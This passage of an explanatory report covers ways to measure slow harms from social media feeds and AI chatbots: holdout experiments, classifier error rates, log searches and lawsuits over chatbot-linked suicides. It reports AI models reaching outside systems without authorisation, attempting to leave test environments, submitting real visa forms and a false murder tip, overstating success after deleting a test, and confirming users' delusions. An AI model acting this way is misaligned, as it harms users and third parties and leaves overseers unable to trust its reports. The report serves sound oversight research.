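| Instagram and teenagers | Unknown | By 2019 | Company researchers, by surveying teenagers | September 2021 | September 2024, with restricted accounts for teenagers | About 5 years |
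| YouTube and extremism | Unknown | Early 2018 | A former engineer, with a program that followed recommendations | Early 2018 | January 2019 | About 1 year |

In the two cases with a known start, somebody noticed the harm within about six months, but the company took years to make a substantial change. Publicity did not guarantee a response. Al Jazeera asked in a headline in June 2014 whether Facebook was amplifying hate speech in Myanmar, four years before the company banned the country's generals. No law then required Facebook to assess such a risk, though some laws now do.

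These four cases are a poor guide to how long discovery usually takes, because the table includes only harms that have been discovered. Suppose half of all such harms take 3 years to find and the other half take 20. A list drawn up in 2026 of harms that began after 2012 would contain only the first kind, so its average would be 3 years, while the true average is 11.5. The cases are also unusually visible. Two became public because one employee copied documents, and a third preceded the flight of 700,000 people. A feature that made many users slightly lonelier might not have been documented inside the company or reported in the news.

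The table also omits warnings that turned out to be wrong. Facebook operates in more than 150 countries, and nobody outside the company knows how many other activists predicted violence that never came. This makes it hard to say how strongly the company should have reacted to the first warning about Myanmar. The tenth is much easier to judge, because by then a few more Burmese speakers could have checked the claims cheaply.

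An auditor could avoid both kinds of selection by examining a random sample of past ranking changes, whether or not anybody had complained about them. This would give some idea of how often such changes do harm and how often the harm goes unnoticed, but only the companies have the list of changes needed to draw the sample.

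## Feed experiments and comparisons of whole populations

A user who became angrier after Facebook changed its feed ranking in 2018 might have become angrier anyway. No one can tell whether the ranking made one particular person angrier, but a company can estimate its average effect by giving the new ranking to a random half of a large group and comparing the halves. Elections and bad news affect both halves alike, so the company can use the half on the old ranking as an updated baseline every month.

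### Why short tests miss slow effects

Companies call such a comparison an A/B test and usually run it for days or weeks. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies often use these short tests to decide on changes meant to last much longer.

People may click on a new feature because it is new, or avoid it until they get used to it. According to *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), if an effect is still growing or shrinking when the test ends, the results don't show its long-term size. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora, in which extra ads reduced listening three times as much as a one-month test would have indicated.

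Google had a similar problem with search ads, because people who see poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated this slow learning from the immediate effect of a change. Google showed one group the changed ads and another group the usual ads for about three months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from learning. To track the learning as it happened, Google also showed the changed ads to a different random set of people each day and compared them with the group that had seen those ads for weeks. The results led Google to cut the number of ads on phones by about half over two years. A chatbot company could do the same by giving two groups different models for three months and then the same model for a week.

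Such comparisons have to include people who stop using the product. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that clicks per active user can rise while total engagement falls, because fewer users remain. If a harm causes people to quit, a survey of current users will miss them.

### Twitter's holdout

A holdout group is a random set of users whom a company keeps on an older or simpler system, often for years. When Twitter began ranking its main feed in 2016, it kept 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed the newest posts first. It used another 4%, which got the ranked feed, as a comparison group, and assigned new accounts the same way. By 2020 the two groups included about 9.3 million daily users, nearly 2 million of them in the holdout.

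*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used the two groups to measure how much the ranking spread politicians' posts. An amplification of 50% means that users with the ranked feed were 50% more likely than the other group to see a party's posts. Amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives in Canada, and 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives in Britain. The ranking favoured the main right-wing party in six of the seven countries studied, with no clear difference between the parties in Germany. The researchers found no evidence that it favoured the far left or far right over moderate parties.

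"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter", published in October 2021, covers posts from April to August 2020, when the holdout was nearly four years old. Twitter had already used the holdout to improve its ranking. It could have made the political comparison years earlier, but apparently nobody had published one.

The ranking still affected people in the holdout, because they saw posts that their friends had found through ranked feeds and then shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the measured differences smaller than the true ones. Greater visibility for a party is also not necessarily a harm.

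The study covers too short a period to show whether the tilt was growing. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that right-leaning accounts also gained more visibility than others in February 2023, but it used a different method, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much the tilt changed. Repeating the 2020 calculation every year would have shown any trend.

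### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Visibility is easier to measure than its effect on people. To measure that effect, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move a random sample of users to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). A companion experiment removed reshared posts instead (described in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023).

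Two experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did not need the company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved them up or down people's feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either the ranked or the chronological feed.

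The table gives some effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

| Experiment | Participants | Length | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | Ranked feed to chronological | Less time on the apps; no significant change in polarisation or other key attitudes |
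| Companion experiment | 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | No reshared posts | Less knowledge of the news; no detectable change in polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | 10 days | Fewer or more hostile posts | Feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 on X | 7 weeks | Chronological feed to ranked | Views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
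| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 on X | 7 weeks | Ranked feed to chronological | No significant change in those views |

In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, turning the ranking on changed people's views, but turning it off did not change them back. By a rough calculation from their figures, a difference this large between the two effects would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The ranking led people to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, and people who later switched it off kept following them. However, the users who had the ranking turned on had previously chosen the chronological feed, and they may be easier to influence in this way.

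### What a null result leaves open

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people leave a ranked feed after years of using it. Their result is good evidence that a three-month switch would not have done much to reduce polarisation. It is much weaker evidence about how the ranking had affected those people beforehand, because effects that built up over years may not reverse in three months.

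The comparison feed also changed during the experiment, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*). Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In separate data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency changes caused the whole drop, the usual ranking would have shown between 22% and 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, depending on how much of the experiment the changes affected.

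A slow effect can also be too small to detect in three months. Suppose a feed makes people lonelier by 0.02 standard deviations a year. After ten years the increase would be 0.2 standard deviations, more than twice the effect researchers found when Facebook reached American colleges. After three months it would be 0.005, which none of these experiments could have detected.

### Detecting a change of 0.02 standard deviations

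With two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest effect that a simple comparison will detect 80% of the time is, in standard deviations,

**smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)**

Detecting an effect of 0.02 with two groups of equal size requires n = 2 × (2.8/0.02)², or 39,200 people in each group. The 2.8 allows for a 5% chance of a false positive. If a company compares a small holdout with a far larger group, the holdout needs only 19,600 people. Detecting an effect of 0.005 requires 16 times as many people.

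| Comparison | Group sizes | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| X users who started on the chronological feed | 580 and 626 | 0.16 |
| Guess and colleagues' Facebook users, if evenly split | 11,500 and 11,500 | 0.037 |
| Facebook's survey of its no-ads holdout | 13,449 and 39,717 | 0.028 |

Researchers can detect somewhat smaller effects by adjusting for people's earlier answers, which lowers the first figure to about 0.12. But even the Facebook survey was too small to detect an effect of 0.02 reliably. If a harm grew from zero by 0.02 a year, a survey of that size would probably miss it during the first year and would reach an 80% chance of detecting it after about seventeen months.

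Getting answers to that survey was also hard. Facebook has kept about 0.5% of its users free of ads in their main feed since 2013. In 2022 researchers asked people with and without ads how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The 2025 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reports 53,083 usable answers from 9.6 million invitations. The median amount was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. At that response rate, 19,600 answers would take about 3.6 million invitations.

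People without ads were also more likely to complete the survey (3.1% did, compared with 2.4% of people with ads). If the extra respondents were slightly happier than average, they could create a false difference of 0.02 standard deviations, and a bigger survey would not remove it. The company could reduce this problem by also comparing behavior it can observe for everyone, such as how often people use the product late at night.

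### When a small average hides a large harm

An average change of 0.02 could mean that everyone feels slightly worse, or that 1 person in 100 feels much worse. Suppose scores on a distress questionnaire follow a bell curve, and a score two standard deviations above the average counts as severe distress.

| What happens | Average change | Extra cases of severe distress per 100,000 people | People needed in each group to detect the extra cases |
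|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets worse by 0.02 | 0.02 | 110 | Nearly 300,000 |
| 1 person in 100 gets worse by 2 | 0.02 | 480 | 17,000 |

Counting severe cases requires more than seven times as many people as comparing averages in the first row, but fewer than half as many in the second. A company that doesn't know which kind of harm to expect should therefore do both.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

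A holdout can't show what happens when a whole community adopts a product, because people in the holdout still live among its users. Facebook's early rollout allows a comparison between colleges that had it and colleges that didn't yet. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages before admitting the general public in September 2006.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates Facebook reached each college with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. They compared changes at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges whose access stayed the same. If a measure of poor mental health rose by 0.10 at colleges that had just received Facebook and by 0.02 at the others, the estimated effect would be 0.08. Subtracting one change from the other removes fixed differences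 between colleges and any trend they share.

The actual estimate was 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The effect grew the longer students were exposed, up to two and a half years. It was largest among students whose sex, age and similar characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness, and depression diagnoses and antidepressant use rose in that group.

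The method assumes that mental health would have followed parallel trends at early and late colleges without Facebook. This is questionable because early colleges were more selective and their students already reported worse mental health. The researchers checked for different trends before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time, which doesn't require parallel trends across colleges. The results are fairly convincing for Facebook in 2004–2006, but it was a much simpler product then than today's video feeds.

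The survey answers were complete by spring 2008, and the paper appeared in November 2022. Most of those 14 years passed before anyone asked the question.

### The dispute over teenagers

Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in mental illness among teenagers. The timing is consistent with his argument. Among Americans aged 18 to 23, the number reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to figures that Braghieri and colleagues cite. In three experiments they describe, lasting 1 to 12 weeks, people who were paid to use social media less reported better wellbeing. The college study adds evidence that the harm can affect a whole community.

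Sceptics reply that many other things changed in those years and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use their phones more. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. In a 2023 review, the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Christopher Ferguson reviewed experiments in 2024 and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed experiments lasting a day with others lasting weeks, and that a brief break from social media might cause something like withdrawal.

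Both sides' numbers are compatible with a harm that matters. If half of a population had Facebook and the effect was 0.085 standard deviations, Facebook would explain less than 0.2% of the variation in mental health but would still make 2 more users in every 100 depressed. A small average harm that falls mostly on vulnerable teenagers seems more likely than no harm, but the evidence that it caused most of the rise is weak. Braghieri and colleagues attribute about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students to Facebook's arrival, even under assumptions they call relatively strong.

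Research on chatbots also has difficulty separating cause from effect. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who chose to use the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so it couldn't measure the effect of having one. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of about 54,000 patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use appeared to have made their illness worse. Their count depends on which patients mentioned a chatbot and which clinicians wrote it down. A company could produce better evidence by releasing a feature, such as memory of past conversations, to different regions in random order. Facebook's gradual release to colleges was similar but less random.

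### What a standing holdout would cost and catch

Showing no ads to a holdout of 0.5% of users gives up roughly 0.5% of the revenue from those ads. Keeping 1% of users on a simpler feed probably costs less, although engineers have to maintain two systems. Keeping some chatbot users on an old model would require separate computing capacity, and it would be wrong if the new model were safer. It would make more sense to withhold an optional feature, such as memory or a more affectionate personality.

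*SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, reports that companies usually end long-term holdouts without learning anything from them, and recommends running one only with a clear objective. That is reasonable advice for testing a new button, but with slow harms the right question may not occur to anyone until years later, as happened at Twitter. A company can answer most of the guide's objection by surveying the holdout on a fixed schedule and publishing the results.

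Holdouts are less useful for rare events. Suppose a company holds out a million users, and 10 of them suffer a severe harm in a year. If the rate is twice as high among everyone else, the company would expect 20 cases in a group that size, and chance would produce 10 or fewer about 1% of the time. If the rate is 50% higher, it would expect 15 cases, and chance would produce 10 or fewer about 12% of the time.

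A holdout from Facebook's 2018 ranking change would have given the company stronger evidence of harm, but probably not much earlier warning, since its own surveys had found a problem by that summer. YouTube would have gained more, because a holdout from before 2019 could have supplied the baseline that researchers still lack. Instagram could have withheld particular features from some teenagers and given everyone the same survey to test whether those features caused the problems teenagers reported.

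In Myanmar, a holdout would probably have shown little, because people without the recommended posts would have heard the same rumours from their neighbours, and Facebook users could attack people who had never used it.

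## Measuring rare behaviour in AI companies' own logs

Surveys and experiments pick up harms that people can describe or that change how they behave. A chatbot company can also examine its users' conversations, on a scale nobody outside the company can match, and count behaviour that no user has complained about or even noticed.

The company draws a random sample of conversations. A language model rates each one against a written case definition, and people rate some of the same conversations to see how often the model is wrong. Because the company knows how many conversations it sampled, it can estimate the behaviour's prevalence, the share of conversations that show it, without waiting for complaints or guessing at exposure. The company publishes only totals, so the conversations stay private. OpenAI has released figures of this kind about self-harm.

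### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a classifier flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of the harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). In a million conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 real cases and about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

A constant error would matter little to someone tracking a rise. The trouble starts when the error changes.

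| What changes | Real cases per million | Real cases flagged | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8% |
| The behaviour doubles | 200 | 180 | 1,000 | 1,180 | 15% |
| The false-positive rate drifts from 0.10% to 0.11% | 100 | 90 | 1,100 | 1,190 | 8% |
| The behaviour doubles and sensitivity halves | 200 | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8% |

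The tiny drift in the third row adds slightly more flags than doubling the harm would. It could easily happen if more users began writing thrillers with the chatbot, because a classifier for paranoid beliefs will sometimes flag a character's beliefs as the user's.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests for rare diseases. If they know both error rates, they can correct for them:

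**true prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

In the first row, this gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, which is right. After the drift, a company that still used the old false-positive rate would get 0.021% and conclude that the behaviour had doubled.

The correction depends on accurate error rates, and the false-positive rate is very hard to measure accurately enough. If people read 10,000 harmless conversations, they should find about 10 that the classifier wrongly flagged, but a count of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Depending on the true rate, the corrected prevalence could be anything from below zero to nearly 7 in 10,000. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, a margin as large as the harm's prevalence, people would have to read nearly 400,000 harmless conversations.

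Reading a random sample of the flags takes much less work. Out of 500 flags, readers should find about 41 real cases at the start, 76 if the behaviour has doubled and 38 if only the false-positive rate has drifted. A sample of that size is enough to tell a doubling from a drift. But reading flags can't show that the classifier has started to miss half of the cases, as in the last row of the table. Missed cases make up about 1 in 100,000 of the unflagged conversations at the start, so readers could go through thousands without finding one. The company can instead run a fixed set of known cases through the classifier every month. This will show whether the classifier has got worse at spotting old forms of the behaviour, but not whether a new form has appeared.

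A slower, more careful model can also recheck the flags. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and throws out 95% of the false ones, 81 real and 50 false flags remain, so 62% of the remaining flags are correct. The gain will be smaller if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

Reviewers who see mostly false flags may also get used to dismissing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged flaws in the practice tasks the company uses for training. In some cases human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

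### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

The largest published study of slow psychological harm in a company's logs is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations with the chatbot Claude that might leave people with false beliefs, lead them to adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their own values. They call all three "disempowerment".

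A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they do later, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment. They rated the potential for distorting beliefs as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. They also rated circumstances that might make people easier to influence, such as a mental health crisis.

The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A model then grouped similar cases and summarised them, so that the researchers could learn what was happening without reading users' messages.

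| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe potential for distorting beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for distorting users' beliefs. In most groups of cases where beliefs were at risk, the problem got worse as the conversation went on. The user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. Summaries describe people who had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and then ended relationships or sent angry messages.

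The sample is so large that chance has little effect on the estimates. The 95% interval for adopted beliefs is 0.045% to 0.052%. But this interval doesn't account for classifier errors, which could matter much more. If the classifier wrongly rated just 1 in 5,000 harmless conversations as severe, about a quarter of the 1,140 severe cases would be false positives.

The researchers checked the models against people. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations that had any moderate or severe rating, so the true rates may be a little higher than the published ones. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a person's. That is good agreement on a four-level scale, but this measure treats a model's "severe" and a person's "moderate" as agreement, and the severe rate depends on that distinction. The summaries also showed that a classifier meant to find users who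 treated Claude as their master had mistakenly picked up many who made Claude call *them* master. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise.

The average also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If 5 in every 100 conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.35 percentage points without any change in Claude. Someone would have to track the rate for each subject separately to see whether Claude had got worse.

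### A rise among people who leave ratings

One week in December can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To look further back, the researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. These conversations were from late 2024 to late 2025.

The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The researchers applied the same classifier and instructions to every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about the time of the sharp increase. But the rate kept rising for several months,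 whereas a sudden change in the model's behaviour should have produced more of a jump.

People who leave ratings are not a random sample of users, and their reasons for leaving them can change. The share of ratings that concern a harm can therefore rise even when the harm has not become more common. Suppose that, of 1,000 ratings in a month, 30 concern disempowering conversations, 500 are complaints about failed tasks and 470 concern everything else. If a better model halves the number of failures, and complaints about them fall by half too, 750 ratings remain and the same 30 make up 4% of them instead of 3%.

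Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Signs of vulnerability rose substantially in the same data, which fits both explanations. The trend is a good reason to investigate, but it's weak evidence that Claude was doing more harm per conversation by the end of 2025 than a year earlier.

A company could avoid this ambiguity by classifying a random sample every month and keeping the totals after it deletes the conversations. It still couldn't go back and count a harm it hadn't thought of at the time. Keeping a small random archive of conversations, with users' consent, would solve that, though people who consent may differ from those who don't.

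### Why satisfaction scores stay high

In the same ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of harm. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or judgement, probably because many of them had come back to express regret.

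A company that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore see them rise very slightly as most of these harms spread. Even if every user in a conversation with severe potential for distorting beliefs had given it a thumbs down, the average would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point, assuming they left ratings about as often as other users. Facebook's engagement measures had much the same problem in 2018.

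User preferences can also influence training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers so that a chatbot can learn to give the higher-scoring ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. The highest-scoring answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random. Training with this model would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it wouldn't have fixed it.

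### Searching for single incidents

Random samples work well for a behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, but they are nearly useless for one that has happened only a handful of times, so a company has to search all its logs for events that rare. If a behaviour occurred in seven test runs and the company reviewed a random 1% of all runs, it would have about a 7% chance of seeing any of the seven. It would have to review 28% of the runs to have a 90% chance.

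Anthropic began searching its own logs for rare behaviour in July 2026, after models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It did so because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it normally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests.

According to Anthropic, its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents and announced them on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set that the first search had left out. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

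The classifier missed that incident because the transcripts were not in the collection it searched, so a better classifier would have missed it too. A company can only count cases in the logs it searches, and error rates measured on those logs cannot show that other logs were left out.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A simple first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

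Finding all four again is weak evidence that the search worked. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The company also designed this search after it knew what the four looked like, so the search may have been better at finding those than at finding something new.

The 481 million transcripts are also a poor measure of exposure. Most of them probably came from runs in which Claude had no internet access, so they could not have contained such an incident. If the search missed nothing and found no further cases, the rule of three would put the rate of undiscovered cases below 1 in 160 million transcripts, but a meaningful rate would have to be based on the number of runs with internet access.

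The count also depends on the case definition. Three of the incidents were single runs, and the other consisted of four runs of the same test against the same target, so the total is either four incidents or seven runs. Four is probably the better number for an alarm, because repeated runs of one faulty test are not independent.

### Twenty visa forms

A month later, Anthropic disclosed some milder cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of unwanted behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. These cases came from the company's tests and its own staff's use of Claude, so they do not measure what happened to customers. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

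EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when reviewers discovered them. Anthropic told officials in early October, when the first application had been in the government's system for four or five months.

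The increase from one form to 19 may reflect more testing rather than a higher rate per test. If the company ran 19 times as many tests on that website in August, the rate didn't change. Chance alone would almost never divide 20 independent forms so unevenly between two equally busy months, but the 19 may have come from one batch of nearly identical tests, in which case they weren't independent. To establish that the rate rose, an outsider would need to know how many runs reached the site each month and how many of those ended with a form being sent.

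In another case, on 18 July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

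Both agencies had a record of what Claude had sent them, just as Austin's school district had videos of Waymo's cars, but neither agency had reason to look. The spam filter spared detectives a false lead but also made it less likely that anyone would ask where the tip came from. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip, though by Anderson's dates it took 81 days. Those dates don't show how much of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

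Rates from tests, and forecasts that start from small tests, may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, such as coming across a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task. All six made the right decision less often in the tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were in use. Other tests could err in the opposite direction. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the test was for changed the rate a lot.

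### Tens of thousands of incidents

Companies have described only a small part of the cases they are reviewing. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The report relies on unnamed sources. Some of the incidents happened in the real world and others in tests, including tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The incidents include failed attempts, and most were not known to have caused harm.

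The total number of incidents is very weak evidence of whether models are getting worse. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate produces a large count. In one set of tests, where the task could not be completed without leaving the restricted test environment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get out in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents.

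The total will also keep growing as people search, because each new search raises the reporting fraction. Anthropic has since extended its automated monitoring to most of its other internal use of AI agents. To follow the trend, the company would have to start a new reference period or run the new monitors over a sample of old transcripts.

### What happened to the person afterwards

A chatbot's log doesn't record what happens after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues could identify people who regretted sending a message Claude had written for them only because those people came back and said so. Someone who lost a friend over such a message and never mentioned it would count as a satisfied user. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, and the log can't show whether they later changed their minds or lost their jobs.

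The study also rated each conversation separately, so someone harmed gradually over fifty conversations might have each one rated "mild" and never appear among the severe cases. A company could instead count affected users by linking conversations from the same account, but that means profiling people at their most vulnerable, and many might reasonably object.

Learning about outcomes requires asking users. A company could invite a random sample of users to answer questions about their health and relationships every few months, and to let researchers compare the answers with classifier ratings of their conversations. A correlation would not prove that the chatbot caused the harm, since people already in trouble may seek out the kinds of conversations that the classifier rates as concerning. Combining the survey with a holdout group could come fairly close to proving it.

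Researchers outside the companies can do some of this work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 real sessions with AI programming tools, drawn from a public collection and from the research organisation Transluce's own use. In about 2% of them, the tool seriously overstated its success. For example, one tool reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting a test it couldn't convert. That rate amounts to about 170 cases, which is plenty for estimating it. But a collection of this size would probably contain at most one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, so outsiders need access to a company's logs to study harms that rare.

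METR's agreement with Anthropic allows more than that. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to staff, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, which suits investigating past incidents better than watching for slow changes. It was useful even before METR read anything, because preparing the transcripts revealed the January incident.

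With regular access, an outside group could draw its own sample of flags, check how many were right, and ask which logs the company had left out. It could publish the rate each quarter, even if the company disliked the result, without publishing anyone's conversations.

Comparing companies would help answer the question that the rated conversations left open. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions and rating scales so that others could repeat the measurement on different chatbots. If several companies did this every month, a rise at only one would suggest a problem with its product or its users, while a rise at all of them at once would more likely come from a change in how people use chatbots.

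## Chatbots and self-harm: one question put to every kind of data

Chatbots sometimes encourage suicide or self-harm in people who are thinking about it, or fail to discourage it. Evidence of this harm now appears in nearly every kind of record: news reports, incident databases, lawsuits, company logs, user trials and safety tests. The evidence is mixed on whether the harm has been getting worse.

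### Deaths and lawsuits

In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. His death is probably the first of its kind on public record. Several later deaths took much longer to become public.

| Person | Chatbot | Death | Made public by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Character.AI | November 2023 | Lawsuit, September 2025 | 22 months |
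| Sewell Setzer, 14 | Character.AI | February 2024 | Lawsuit, October 2024 | 8 months |
| Sophie Rottenberg, 29 | ChatGPT | February 2025 | Mother's essay, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | April 2025 | Lawsuit, August 2025 | 4 months |

The delays seem to be shrinking, but with a 22-month delay, a death in April 2025 would not become public until February 2027.

For some deaths, the only record of a chatbot's role is its own log. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Rottenberg confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, her best friend or her therapist. Even a careful review of her medical records would have missed the chatbot's role in her last months.

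National death statistics can't reliably reveal a small effect of chatbots on suicide. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a third of them used a chatbot every week, those deaths would include about 16,000 users even with no effect from chatbots. If chatbots raised that number by 1%, there would be 160 more deaths, but chance alone typically moves the national total by about 220.

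The lawsuits contain much more detail. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, one suit alleges that ChatGPT helped a teenager plan his death after he told it about four earlier suicide attempts. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, so no jury decided whether Character.AI's chatbot had caused those harms.

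OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had combined a number of the suits against the company into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The company asked people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out important facts. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, as The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports, and Florida brought its own case.

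*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped bring it. The eight states coordinated their suits, used the same lawyers and shared long passages of text, so their suits provide little more evidence than one would. An alarm based on the number of lawsuits would still have gone off that week.

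### The update that users liked

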